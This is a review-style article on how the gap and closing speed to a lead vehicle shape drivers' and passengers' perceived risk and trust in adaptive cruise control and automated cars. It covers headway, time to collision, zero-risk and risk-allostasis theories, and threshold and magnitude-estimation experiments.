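# How the gap and closing speed to the vehicle ahead shape perceived risk and trust in automated vehicles

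## What do gap, closing speed, perceived risk and trust mean?

Cars with driving automation can keep their distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver only watches. In traffic psychology and human factors (the study of how people and machines work together), perceived risk is the driver's judgement of how dangerous the moment is, and trust is the driver's judgement of how far to rely on the system. Both affect whether people use the automation and how carefully they use it. He, Stapel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* that the automation will not deliver its benefits for safety and traffic flow unless the public widely accepts it. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) also worry that drivers may come to trust a reliable system so much that they stop watching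 the road and are then badly placed to take over.

Much of this research concerns how close the vehicle ahead is and how quickly it is getting closer. Researchers describe these with several measures that are easy to confuse.

### Gap, closing speed and the measures that combine them

Picture two cars in one lane. The following car carries the person whose judgement is of interest, and the lead car is directly in front of it. The gap is the distance in metres from the front of the following car to the rear of the lead car. The closing speed is the following car's speed minus the lead car's speed, so it is positive while the gap shrinks and negative while it grows. Three further measures follow by division:

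- time headway (THW) = gap ÷ speed of the following car
- time to collision (TTC) = gap ÷ closing speed
- inverse time to collision (1/TTC) = closing speed ÷ gap

A car travels at 27.8 m/s (100 km/h), 27.8 m behind a lead car travelling at 22.2 m/s (80 km/h). Its THW is 27.8 ÷ 27.8 = 1.0 s. The closing speed is 5.6 m/s, so the TTC is 27.8 ÷ 5.6, or about 5 s, and 1/TTC is about 0.2 per second.

THW and TTC are both in seconds but measure different things. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure how critical a traffic situation is, defines THW as the time the following car needs to reach the lead car's current position, and TTC as the time until the two cars touch, with both of them moving. The lead car's speed therefore does not affect THW. In the table, the following car always travels at 27.8 m/s, and only what is in front of it changes.

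| Situation | Lead car's speed | Gap | THW | Closing speed | TTC | 1/TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 22.2 m/s | 27.8 m | 1.0 s | 5.6 m/s | 5 s | 0.2 per s |
| Lead car at the same speed | 27.8 m/s | 27.8 m | 1.0 s | 0 | none | 0 |
| Lead car pulling away | 30.6 m/s | 27.8 m | 1.0 s | −2.8 m/s | none | −0.1 per s |
| Lead car standing still | 0 | 27.8 m | 1.0 s | 27.8 m/s | 1 s | 1.0 per s |
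| Same speed, much shorter gap | 27.8 m/s | 5.6 m | 0.2 s | 0 | none | 0 |

In the first four rows THW stays at 1.0 s, although one of them is ordinary motorway following and another is a second away from a crash. The second and last rows show the blind spot of TTC. With equal speeds there is no collision to count down to, so a car 5.6 m behind another at 100 km/h gets the same TTC as one 27.8 m behind. Researchers treat that missing value either as undefined or, as in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, as infinite. Neither is convenient in a statistical model, and this is one practical attraction of 1/TTC, which simply passes through zero. (It also has a link to what the eye sees as an object approaches, a matter for the section on closing speed.)

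THW divided by TTC equals the closing speed divided by the following car's own speed. In the example, that ratio is 0.2 because the car is closing at a fifth of its own speed. The same THW can therefore occur with very different TTCs, depending on the lead car's speed.

The entry *Time Headway (THW)* in the online catalogue Criticality Metrics lists official recommendations and thresholds for fines. Germany recommends 1.8 s and fines drivers below 0.9 s, Austria recommends 2 s and fines drivers below 0.4 s, and Sweden recommends 3 s and sets its threshold at 1 s. At a THW of 1.0 s, the example car is closer than all three countries recommend, but not close enough for a fine in Germany or Austria.

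### Where definitions slip

Published headways are not always comparable, because authors use the word in two ways. Highway engineers measure the time between the front of one vehicle and the front of the next passing a fixed point, which includes the length of the lead vehicle. Human factors researchers usually measure from the lead vehicle's rear bumper. Green calculates in *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate* that a 1.0 s gap between 4.7 m cars at 96 km/h is a 1.17 s headway by the engineers' definition. The difference is far larger behind a long lorry. *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2015, reaffirmed 2023), from the engineering standards body SAE International, aims to make results from different studies easier to compare. From here on, THW means the time from the lead vehicle's rear bumper to the following vehicle's front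 bumper.

When another vehicle cuts into the gap, it is unclear at what point it becomes the lead car. Green raises a similar question about a driver changing lanes, where the vehicle ahead in the new lane could become the lead car once any part of the driver's own car is in that lane, once more than half of it is, or only once all of it is. The choice matters for cut-ins because the recorded gap drops suddenly when the lead car changes. If a car merges 15 m ahead of the example car, which had 60 m of clear road before, THW drops from 2.2 s to 0.5 s in a single step of the data, even though the occupant had seen the other car drifting across for some time.

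TTC also assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed and path. Hayward introduced it in 1972 as the time they would take to collide if they did. According to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), it is still the measure that researchers use most to judge how critical a situation is. But the lead car may brake, and *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* includes a variant, potential time to collision, that allows for constant braking by the lead car. If the lead car in the example starts to brake at 3 m/s², the time left before contact is about 2.8 s, rather than the 5 s given by the ordinary formula.

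TTC changes from moment to moment, but a study often needs one number for a whole encounter, usually the minimum. Another option is the total time TTC stays below a chosen limit, which distinguishes brief periods of low TTC from long ones. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* leaves open which summary is best and suggests that only comparative experiments can settle the question.

### Perceived risk and actual risk

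Actual risk is the probability of a crash combined with its severity. Perceived risk is how dangerous the situation feels to the person in the car. The two can differ, and perceived risk varies a great deal between people depending on their experience, personality and attitude, so He and colleagues treat them separately. Some researchers, including Nordhoff and colleagues, ask about perceived safety instead, which is the same judgement expressed as safety rather than danger.

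Two situations with the same TTC can carry different actual risk. Suppose the following car approaches a standing queue at 27.8 m/s (100 km/h) from 139 m away. Its TTC is 5 s, the same as in the worked example. If nobody brakes, it hits the queue at 100 km/h, whereas the car in the worked example hits the lead car at a closing speed of 20 km/h. The approach to the queue also requires harder braking. To avoid contact with a lead car that holds its speed, the following car must slow at a rate of at least the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. That is about 0.6 m/s² in the worked example, which is very light braking, and 2.8 m/s² for the queue.

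The probability of an accident also depends on things the formula leaves out, such as a wet road, worn tyres or a sensor that has lost the lead car. Engineers therefore call such formulas surrogate measures of safety, and judge their validity by how closely they track the real probability and severity of accidents. A measure could track these well but track what people feel badly, or the reverse.

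### Why a feeling of risk matters to a driver

Theories of driver behaviour differ on the role that the feeling of risk plays. *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (Lewis-Evans, 2012) describes the two accounts most relevant here.

The psychologist Ray Fuller explains how people drive in terms of task difficulty, which rises as the demands of driving approach the driver's capability. Demand depends on speed, traffic, weather and road layout. Experience raises capability, and fatigue or alcohol lowers it. If demand exceeds capability, the driver loses control. Fuller proposed that each driver has a preferred range of difficulty and stays inside it mainly by changing speed. In 2008 he recast this as risk allostasis theory, in which drivers sense how difficult the task is from how much risk they feel. Allostasis means staying stable by making changes. The preferred range can shift with circumstances,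 so a driver who is late may accept more difficulty. On this account, someone in the example car who finds 5 s to collision a little too risky eases off the accelerator, and the feeling of risk subsides.

Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala had taken a different view in the 1970s. In their zero-risk theory, motives such as reaching the destination or enjoying the drive push people to go faster and closer. But Summala and Näätänen write in *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions* that drivers satisfy those motives without feeling any risk of an accident. Drivers stay safe by keeping learned safety margins, and Summala's later work gives particular weight to margins in time, including TTC. The feeling of risk is normally absent and comes on as an alarm when the driver breaches a margin. The theory implies that the threshold for fear shifts with experience, so habitual drivers end up keeping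 margins that are too short without feeling that anything is wrong.

If people rate how risky it feels as THW shrinks from 3 s to 0.5 s, Fuller's theory implies that their ratings will rise throughout. Zero-risk theory implies that the ratings will stay near the minimum until THW falls below some threshold, and only then rise.

Critics of zero-risk theory ask how drivers can know that risk has become too high without monitoring it all along. Lewis-Evans thinks this misreads the theory, in which drivers monitor the distances and timings of the control task and feel risk when a margin is breached. Fuller's theory is hard to disprove because nobody has established how wide the preferred range is. If a driver does not react to a change, a defender can always reply that the change was too small to take the driver outside the range. Summala also doubts the ratings, since people asked to score both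 "difficulty" and "risk" may not distinguish between the two words.

Both theories describe a driver who controls the speed. When a machine controls it, a feeling of risk leads less directly to a change in speed. The person can brake, switch the system off, or tolerate the feeling. A decision model cited by He and colleagues extends Fuller's idea to this case, with the driver deactivating the automation once the risk feels unacceptable. Whether a driver reaches that point depends partly on trust.

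### Trust

He and colleagues mention a survey that counted 18 common definitions of trust. The most cited definition comes from research on organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to them, and is willing to depend on it whether or not they can monitor or control the other. For a person in a following car, the other party is the automation, and the action that matters is slowing down in time.

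This definition makes trust a willingness, which Mayer and Davis distinguish from the risk-taking that may follow from it. Someone who keeps their foot off the brake because an experimenter told them to is relying on the car without necessarily trusting it. The definition also requires something to be at stake, since nobody can be vulnerable where nothing can go wrong. Risk is therefore part of the idea of trust, which makes it hard to say whether perceived risk or trust comes first. A section below covers this dispute.

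In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) applied the concept to machines, arguing that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or circumstances too unforeseen, for the user to understand it completely. Few drivers know how their car's radar picks out a lead vehicle, so how much they rely on it depends partly on trust. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, rather than as much trust as possible. If a car follows moving traffic well but reacts late to stationary vehicles, a calibrated driver relaxes behind the 80 km/h car in the worked example and gets ready to brake for the queue.

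Psychologists distinguish between a person's general disposition to trust, the trust that a particular situation prompts, and the trust that the person has learned. Initial learned trust exists before the first drive and comes from reputation, brand, instructions and experience with similar systems. Dynamic learned trust develops in use, as the person sees how the car performs. For example, a buyer may start with great confidence in a brand and lose much of it the first time the car brakes later than they would have.

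Different questions can measure different kinds of trust. After each encounter, He and colleagues asked people, "How dangerous do you think was the previous event?", and then how far they trusted the automation, given how it had just performed. The wording of the trust question suggests that it measured dynamic learned trust. A survey of people who have never used such a car can measure only the trust they have before using one.

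### What the automation does, and what is left for the person

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed set by the driver and, when it meets a slower vehicle, drops back to a set time headway. He and colleagues simulated a system with a desired speed of 100 km/h and a desired time gap of 1.2 s, or about 33 m at that speed. The car in the worked example is closer than this and still closing in, as might happen just after a cut-in, so the ACC should already be braking.

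ACC alone leaves the steering to the driver. Level 2 automation, on SAE International's scale of driving automation, adds steering support that keeps the car in its lane. Despite the name, the driver still has to supervise everything. Nordhoff and colleagues told their respondents that these drivers must keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, or touch it periodically. From Level 3 upwards, the person may turn their attention elsewhere. At Level 3 they must be ready to take over if the system prompts them, but in a car that needs no human fallback, everyone on board is a passenger.

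These roles change what a person is judging when they call a moment dangerous. In the example with 5 s to collision, a driver in manual control judges their own ability to slow down, and already knows whether they are about to. A Level 2 supervisor has the harder task of judging whether the car has detected the slower vehicle, whether it will brake enough, and how long they can wait before braking themselves. Finding out takes up part of the 5 s. A passenger has no brake pedal, so only the first two questions apply, and they are almost completely vulnerable in the sense of Mayer and colleagues' definition.

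In Fuller's terms, the capability that has to match the demand now belongs partly or wholly to the machine, and the person can only estimate it. The same gap and closing speed may therefore feel different in each of the three roles, and a rating from one role can't be assumed to apply to another. The object of trust also changes, because a person driving manually has no automation to trust, only the driver ahead.

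## How much risk do people feel at a steady following distance?

When both cars travel at the same speed, there is no TTC, so THW measures how closely one follows the other. A car with ACC reaches this state once it has settled behind another vehicle. Steady following like this is the simplest case for studying how much risk people feel.

Fuller's theory predicts that felt risk rises smoothly as time headway (THW) shrinks, while zero-risk theory predicts almost no felt risk until THW falls below a threshold. Experiments support both predictions, but they used very different methods to measure felt risk.

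### Comparing one scene with another

The best support for smooth growth comes from Kondoh (2019), in *Development of Individually Tailored Risk Feeling Formula Based on Drivers' Perception-Action System*, who used magnitude estimation. In this technique, which goes back to the psychologist Stevens in the 1950s, a person experiences a standard stimulus, then another one, and says how many times stronger the second felt. Stevens found that the answers usually follow a power law:

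felt strength = k × (physical strength)ⁿ

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent n describes how feeling grows with the stimulus. For brightness, n is about 0.33, so doubling the light makes it seem only about 1.3 times as bright. For electric shock, n is about 3.5, so doubling the current makes the shock feel about eleven times as strong. When n is 1, feeling grows in proportion to the stimulus.

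Kondoh varied 1/THW, the following car's speed divided by the gap, which rises as the following car gets faster or closer. Participants sat in a fixed simulator with no engine noise or vibration. They followed a lead car for 10 seconds, saw it vanish for 2 seconds, then followed it again in a second scene and said aloud how many times as risky it felt as the first. In one series, both cars drove at 100 km/h while the gap varied between 97 m and 14 m. In the other, the gap stayed at 20 m while the speed varied between about 20 and 144 km/h. Each series had ten participants and covered the same range of 1/THW, from 0.29 per second (a THW of 3.5 s) to 2.0 per second (0.5 s).

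The exponent came out at 0.93 when the gap changed and 1.05 when the speed changed. Felt risk was therefore roughly proportional to 1/THW, and halving the headway about doubled it. The two fitted curves also lie almost on top of each other, which suggests that people responded to the ratio of speed to gap and not to either one alone. Kondoh thinks this may be because drivers judge distance badly while they are moving and rely instead on how fast the scene streams towards them. (He later adds a term for closing speed, which the next section takes up.)

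The fit is very close, but it describes the averages of ten people, and no pair of scenes differed by more than a factor of two in 1/THW. Nobody compared 3.5 s with 0.5 s directly, so Kondoh assembled the full range from overlapping comparisons. He also had no scenes without a lead car, so some of the extra risk at 144 km/h may have come from the speed itself. Participants had to give a ratio even if they felt no risk in either scene, and they could have based it on how much closer the lead car looked. In summarising his results, Kondoh describes the estimates as perceived closeness as well as felt risk.

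### Rating one scene at a time

Lewis-Evans got a different result in an experiment published with De Waard and Brookhuis in 2010. Forty people aged 19 to 30 drove along a simulated residential street behind another car at 50 km/h. The simulator held the speed and headway, much as ACC would, and the participants only steered. They drove for about three minutes at each of eight headways, from 0.5 to 4.0 s in 0.5 s steps, in random order. After each drive they rated the risk they had felt from 1 ("no risk") to 7 ("maximum risk"), along with difficulty, effort and comfort.

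Average risk ratings stayed below 2 until the headway fell to about 2 s, and then climbed. Lewis-Evans checked this by fitting one straight line to the ratings between 4.0 and 2.5 s and another to those between 2.0 and 0.5 s. Headway accounted for 3% of the variation in the longer range and 33% in the shorter one. These figures are for driving on the right, as the Dutch participants normally did. Lewis-Evans expected that driving on the unfamiliar left side might move or remove the threshold near 2 s, but it made almost no difference.

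Driving experience also made little difference. People who had driven between 300 and 9,000 km in total gave much the same ratings as people who had driven up to 350,000 km. This counts slightly against zero-risk theory, which holds that the threshold shifts as drivers get used to short margins. Lewis-Evans suggests that drivers may learn their thresholds early. He also acknowledges that a seven-point scale may be too coarse to register small changes in feeling, and that asking about risk draws attention to it. He thinks the second point supports his own view, because many people reported no risk at long headways even when asked about it.

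Siebert, Oehl and Pfister (2014), in *The influence of time headway on subjective driver states*, repeated the experiment with 33 students at 50, 100 and 150 km/h and found the same bend at all three speeds. At the longest headway, 4.0 s, most students ticked "no risk" (21 at 50 km/h, 24 at 100 km/h and 18 at 150 km/h). A sizeable minority still reported some risk, even at 50 km/h, where 4.0 s leaves 56 m of empty road ahead. At 150 km/h, the ratings also rose slightly as the headway shortened from 4.0 to 2.5 s, where a strict threshold account predicts no change.

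On a second, verbal scale in the same experiment, participants on average rated headways of 2.0 s or more as "harmless", 1.0 s as "unpleasant" and 0.5 s as "dangerous".

The headways people chose depended on how the experimenter worded the request. Lewis-Evans told participants to follow as closely as they could while still feeling comfortable, and they settled at about 1.7 s. Siebert and colleagues asked for the distance people would keep in real driving and got about 3 s at the two lower speeds and 4 s at 150 km/h.

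### Finding the point where it starts to feel risky

Half-second steps are coarse, since each one is nearly 14 m at 100 km/h. To find the threshold more exactly, Siebert, Oehl and colleagues (2017), in *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following*, used the method of limits, an old technique for finding the weakest stimulus that a person can detect. In a 1934 hearing experiment, for example, Brecher raised the frequency of a very low tone until listeners first heard it. In other runs, he lowered the frequency of an audible tone until they no longer heard it. He then averaged the frequencies at which listeners began or stopped hearing the tone to get the threshold.

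Siebert and colleagues did the same with headway. The simulated car started 4.0 s behind the lead car, and the headway shrank by half a second every 20 seconds until the participant said "now" to report that the distance had become risky. A finer run in steps of 0.1 s then located that point more precisely. Other runs started at 0.5 s and lengthened the headway until the distance no longer felt risky. Of the 38 students, 18 reported on risk and 20 on comfort. Siebert and colleagues kept the two groups separate because, in the earlier experiments, the same people had rated risk, comfort, difficulty and effort, and their ratings rose and fell almost together.

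The average risk threshold was 1.91 s at 50 km/h, 1.93 s at 100 km/h and 1.82 s at 150 km/h. These times correspond to distances of about 26, 54 and 76 m, so people were evidently judging something close to time headway, though nobody had told them that the steps were in seconds. Thresholds varied between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 s, but someone with a short threshold at one speed usually had a short one at the others too (the correlations between speeds were 0.81 or more). Siebert and colleagues had expected people to lose their comfort before they began to feel risk, but the comfort thresholds were slightly, though not reliably, shorter than the risk thresholds.

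People also started to feel at risk at a longer headway when the gap was shrinking than the headway at which they stopped feeling at risk when it was growing. The same headway, around 2 s, could therefore count as risky in the first case and safe in the second. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because all runs started from the same two headways, and Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that participants who know a change is coming tend to report it early.

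The experiment precisely locates the distance at which participants start to call a gap risky, but it can't show whether they felt any risk before that point. Participants could only report that a distance was risky or that it was not. Siebert and colleagues justify this with earlier evidence for a threshold, which they take to mean that a researcher can ask whether someone feels risk without asking how much. But a person whose sense of risk grew smoothly would also start reporting risk once that feeling passed the level they call risky.

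### Does giving up control change the headway people want?

In the fixed-headway experiments, the simulator kept the distance and participants steered. In their 2017 study, Siebert and colleagues also had participants use the pedals to move to the headway where risk, or the loss of comfort, began or ended. The risk threshold was about 1.9 s in both modes. The comfort threshold was about 1.7 s when the simulator kept the distance and 1.9 s when participants did. Across both groups, the difference between modes just missed statistical significance (p = .05), and practice could explain it, since everyone did the assisted runs first. Individual results correlated closely between modes, so people who tolerated a short headway in one usually tolerated it in the other.

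Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025), in *From Manual to Automated Driving*, found a clearer difference in the opposite direction. Their 28 participants drove a simulator manually, then set the headway they wanted from ACC, which was generally longer than the one they had kept themselves. How much longer depended on their driving style, personality and manual headway. Siebert and colleagues measured where discomfort starts rather than which headway people prefer, so the two results could both hold if people would tolerate the same minimum distance under automation but want more margin in normal use.

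In both studies, participants did part of the driving at some stage. Siebert and Wallis (2019) removed the driving task entirely in *How speed and visibility influence preferred headway distances in highly automated driving*. Their 35 participants sat in a simulated car that steered and kept its distance by itself, and moved a lever to rate their comfort with the distance to the lead vehicle, from fully uncomfortable (0%) through neutral (50%) to fully comfortable (100%). They rated ten headways at three speeds, with clear visibility, in fog, and behind a truck. The table shows the shortest headway that the median participant rated as more comfortable than neutral, next to the thresholds from the 2017 experiment.

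| Speed | Risk threshold, Siebert and colleagues | Comfort threshold, Siebert and colleagues | Shortest comfortable THW, Siebert and Wallis, clear | In fog | Behind a truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.91 s | 1.71 s | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.93 s | 1.65 s | 1.25 s | 1.75 s | 1.75 s |
| 150 km/h | 1.82 s | 1.71 s | 1.0 s | 1.25 s | 1.5 s |

This experiment did not find a constant headway across speeds. At a THW of 1.0 s in clear weather, the typical lever position was 29% at 50 km/h, 42% at 100 km/h and 51% at 150 km/h. Passengers seem to have responded partly to the distance in metres, which at 1.0 s is only 14 m at 50 km/h but 42 m at 150 km/h. Both experiments used a city street, a country road and a motorway for the three speeds, so the scenery does not explain why speed mattered in only one of them. The difference may come from the loss of control, the much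 shorter scenes (10 seconds each) or the new lever method. Siebert and Wallis could not separate these explanations without a condition in which people drove themselves. Their result matches how automated vehicles now behave on the road. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) describes automated vehicles that keep longer headways at low speed than at medium and high speeds, though this reflects the cars' settings, not how passengers feel.

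People wanted more room in fog and behind trucks, a full second more at 50 km/h. At 150 km/h in clear weather, comfort kept rising with headway and reached 97% at 4.0 s. In fog it levelled off at around 60%, a difference that no formula based on THW alone would predict. At 4.0 s the lead car was 167 m ahead and visibility ended at 200 m, so Siebert and Wallis suspect that people feared losing sight of it. The truck results are harder to interpret, because a truck is bigger than a car and also blocks the view. Drivers who control their own distance also seem to want more room behind trucks. In a simulator study of a motorway, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), drivers kept headways under 1.5 s for 28% of the time they followed cars and 13% of the time they followed trucks.

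Using the automation may change the gap people prefer. *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and Torrao, 2021) cites evidence that drivers follow more closely in manual driving after using ACC. Most of the participants described above were students in their twenties who tried the system for about an hour, so their thresholds may differ from those of someone who has used it for a year.

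### Do the two accounts conflict?

Less than it seems, because a smooth curve can look like a threshold. Suppose Kondoh is right and felt risk is exactly proportional to 1/THW, and suppose that people rate a headway of 0.5 s as 5 on the seven-point scale, where 1 means no risk. The ratings at other headways then follow:

| THW | 4.0 s | 3.0 s | 2.5 s | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
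| 1/THW (per s) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Rating | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The rating rises by 0.3 points as THW shortens from 4.0 to 2.5 s, and by 3 points as it shortens from 2.0 to 0.5 s. Plotted against THW, this looks like a flat line that bends upwards at about 2 s. Measured ratings are close to this. In the 2014 experiment, the average rating at 4.0 s was between 1.45 and 1.76, depending on speed, and in Lewis-Evans's experiment average ratings passed 2 only when the headway fell below about 2 s.

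Splitting the data and fitting two lines does little to distinguish the accounts. Individual ratings at 4.0 s had a standard deviation of about one point. With that much scatter, a rise of 0.3 points would explain roughly 1% of the variation, and in a sample of 33 or 40 people it would usually fail a significance test. In the two experiments, the figure for risk in that range was between 1% and 5%. Most of those results would be consistent with both a truly flat line and Kondoh's curve.

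The number of people who ticked "no risk" at 4.0 s is evidence for a threshold. But on Kondoh's formula the feeling at 4.0 s is an eighth of the feeling at 0.5 s, and someone with a feeling that faint has to choose between 1 and 2 on the scale and may well round down. Siebert and Wallis used a lever that people could move well past neutral, and comfort kept improving far beyond 2 s. At 100 km/h in clear weather, the typical lever position was 58% at 2.0 s and 73% at 4.0 s. However, a passenger may find 4 s more pleasant than 2 s without having felt in any danger at 2 s.

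If every driver has a sharp threshold for feeling risk but the thresholds differ, the average over drivers is a smooth curve. With the mean and spread that Siebert and colleagues measured in 2017, about one driver in six would feel risk at 2.5 s and half would at 1.9 s. So a smooth group average such as Kondoh's does not show that any one person's feeling of risk grows smoothly, nor does the bend in Lewis-Evans's averages show that any one person's feeling switches on at a threshold.

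Earlier studies of speed and perceived risk also got different results with different methods. Lewis-Evans describes how Fuller and colleagues showed people videos of a road at increasing speeds and found that ratings of risk rose steadily with speed. When he and Rothengatter put people in a simulator and mixed up the order of the speeds, the ratings stayed flat at first and then climbed. Seeing the speed increase step by step may encourage people to raise their rating each time, even if they feel no more risk. Simulators and videos differ in other ways too, so the order may not fully explain the results.

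Both accounts predict that a group's ratings of a steady headway will change little above about 2 s and a great deal below it. They differ on whether a driver at a long headway feels a faint risk or none, which matters mainly to theories of why people drive as they do. The headways people actually choose are harder to explain with zero-risk theory. If the threshold were about 1.9 s everywhere, the drivers on the simulated motorway, who kept less than 1.5 s for more than a quarter of their time behind cars, would have felt risk for much of an ordinary drive. They were not asked whether they did. Their threshold may have been lower, or they may have accepted some risk in return for not being cut off or left behind. Siebert and colleagues point out that their own participants had no reason to hurry and could not overtake, so they had nothing to gain by getting closer.

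## What does closing speed add to the feeling of risk?

Closing speed is zero in steady following. The worked example has the same gap and THW as steady following 27.8 m behind another car at 100 km/h, but the gap is shrinking. Any difference in felt risk between the two scenes comes from closing speed.

### What the driver sees

Drivers cannot read off their closing speed, but they can see the lead car's image growing, which researchers call looming. A car of width W at a distance D fills an angle of roughly W/D in the driver's view (in radians, as long as D is much larger than W). When the distance shrinks at a closing speed v, the angle grows at a rate of W × v/D². Dividing that rate by the angle itself gives the growth relative to the image's present size:

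(W × v/D²) ÷ (W/D) = v/D = 1/TTC

The width cancels out. In the worked example, a lead car 1.7 m wide fills about 3.5° and grows by 0.7° per second, a fifth of its size. A lorry 2.5 m wide would fill about 5.2° and grow by 1.0° per second, which is also a fifth. The driver could therefore judge how soon contact will come without knowing the size, distance or speed of the vehicle ahead. (Strictly, D starts at the driver's eye, a couple of metres behind the front bumper, so at very short gaps the image grows more slowly than 1/TTC suggests.)

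Lee proposed in 1976 that drivers control their braking using the size of the image of the vehicle ahead divided by the rate at which it grows, a ratio now called tau. *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control* explains that tau, like TTC, equals the time to contact only while the approach speed stays constant. Lee suggested that drivers deal with changes in speed by continually updating the estimate as the image changes.

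Kondoh thinks 1/TTC describes what drivers perceive better than TTC does. Drivers can see the image of the vehicle ahead grow, but he doubts that they convert that growth into a number of seconds in the second or two available. Most earlier experiments that asked people to judge the time to contact found that they underestimated it.

### Noticing that the gap is shrinking

Kondoh tested how much looming people need before they notice it. Eight men in a moving-base simulator followed a lead car at 100 km/h, with a gap of 20, 30, 40 or 60 m. The lead car braked at a constant rate between 1 and 9 m/s². The men rested their right foot on the brake pedal and pressed it as soon as they saw the car getting closer. The computer controlled their speed until then.

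The 1/TTC at the moment of pressing was higher for shorter starting gaps, but 1/TTC keeps rising during the time people take to press a pedal. For example, if the lead car brakes at 5 m/s² and the driver notices when 1/TTC reaches 0.07 per second, then 0.44 s later 1/TTC is 0.11 per second for a starting gap of 60 m and 0.19 for a gap of 20 m. Kondoh therefore measured how quickly each man pressed the pedal when a brake light came on, about 0.44 s on average, and subtracted that time. After the correction, 1/TTC was nearly the same for all four starting gaps, and the men differed little from one another. *A Study on Perception and Action* (Kondoh and Miyake, 2012) puts the threshold at about 0.07 per second, a TTC of about 14 s.

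At that threshold, a driver 20 m behind would notice a closing speed of 1.4 m/s (5 km/h), but a driver 60 m behind would notice it only at 4.2 m/s (15 km/h). People in this experiment evidently weren't responding to closing speed alone. They weren't responding to the growth of the image in degrees per second either, since at the threshold that would be three times as fast at 20 m as at 60 m. The experiment doesn't show whether the threshold also holds at 150 m, where the same relative growth would be a much smaller change in degrees.

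People may not notice closing at one fixed value of 1/TTC. In *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, participants pressed a key when the image of a car began to grow as if the car were braking gently 20 or 40 m ahead. The study models detection as a process in which evidence builds up over time until the person responds. On that account, people would notice slow growth at a lower 1/TTC than fast growth, because they have longer to gather evidence. Kondoh's averages over nine braking rates could hide such a difference. Subtracting the reaction time to a brake light may also remove too little time, since a light coming on is much easier to notice than an image starting to grow.

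In traffic, drivers often see the lead car's brake lights before they notice looming. *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations* describes a simulator experiment in which drivers responded faster when these lights worked, because gentle braking is hard to detect from looming alone.

Drivers seem to treat it as a sign of safety when they are not closing on the car ahead. Tijerina, Barickman and Mazzae (2004), in *Driver Eye Glance Behavior During Car Following*, recorded where 60 people looked on more than 6,500 miles of American highways and city streets. Drivers generally looked away from the road when the closing speed was close to zero, with little regard for the gap or THW. This works well unless the lead car brakes suddenly, which Tijerina and colleagues suggest may be why inattention contributes to so many rear-end crashes.

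In steady traffic, drivers also rarely close on the vehicle ahead fast enough to notice. Kondoh had ten men drive about 460 km each on an uncongested Japanese motorway, and for each of them 1/TTC was below 0.07 per second for at least 99% of their following time. If the simulator threshold applies on the road, looming adds to felt risk only in short episodes, although these include those that end in a crash.

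### Judging how fast the gap is closing

To measure how strong an approach seemed to people, and not just whether they noticed it, Kondoh again used magnitude estimation, as he had for steady following. At a desktop simulator, nine people in their early twenties watched a lead car approach from 40, 80, 120, 160 or 200 m and judged the strength of each approach against a standard one.

In one condition, the closing speed was constant, between 5.6 and 27.8 m/s. The exponent averaged 0.98, so an approach at twice the closing speed seemed about twice as strong. In the other condition, the lead car braked at a constant rate between 1 and 9 m/s². The exponent was 0.57, so doubling the braking rate made the approach seem only about 1.5 times as strong.

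Kondoh explains the lower exponent for braking with 1/TTC. If both cars start at the same speed and the lead car brakes at a rate r, the closing speed is √(2 × r × s) once the gap has shrunk by a distance s. At the same remaining gap, 1/TTC therefore grows with the square root of the braking rate. Raising the rate from 5 to 9 m/s², a factor of 1.8, raises 1/TTC by a factor of only 1.34. If people judge approach in proportion to 1/TTC, the exponent for braking should be 0.5, close to the 0.57 he found. Expressed in terms of 1/TTC, the exponent becomes 1.13, close to the 0.98 for constant closing speed, but this is the same result in different units and does not add independent support.

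Kondoh, Furuyama and colleagues (2014), in *Direct Evidence of the Inverse of TTC Hypothesis for Driver's Perception*, conclude that drivers perceive closing as 1/TTC in both the constant-speed and braking conditions, but their experiment does not separate 1/TTC from closing speed. In each comparison, both approaches began at the same gap, so an approach at 22.2 m/s had twice the closing speed and twice the 1/TTC of one at 11.1 m/s. The braking condition shows that people did not judge the braking rate itself. It does not show whether they used closing speed or 1/TTC, because at the same remaining gap both grow with the square root of the braking rate.

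The square root also assumes that people compared the approaches at the same gap. If they instead compared them at the same time after braking began, closing speed would be proportional to the braking rate, and the exponent should be near 1.

A better test would compare approaches from different gaps, such as 5.6 m/s at 40 m with 11.1 m/s at 80 m. 1/TTC is the same in both, but the closing speed is twice as high in the second. The best evidence for 1/TTC so far comes from the detection experiment, which did vary the gap, but that experiment was about noticing an approach rather than judging its strength. People in the estimation experiment judged how strongly the car was approaching, not how dangerous it felt.

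### One formula for headway and closing

Kondoh, Yamamura and colleagues (2008), in *Identification of Visual Cues and Quantification of Drivers' Perception of Proximity Risk*, proposed that felt risk is the sum of a headway term and a closing term:

risk feeling = a/THW + b/TTC

The constants a and b weight the two terms. Kondoh takes the first to express latent risk, meaning that the cars will not collide if nothing changes, but the lead car might do something unexpected. The second expresses present danger, because the cars will collide unless somebody acts.

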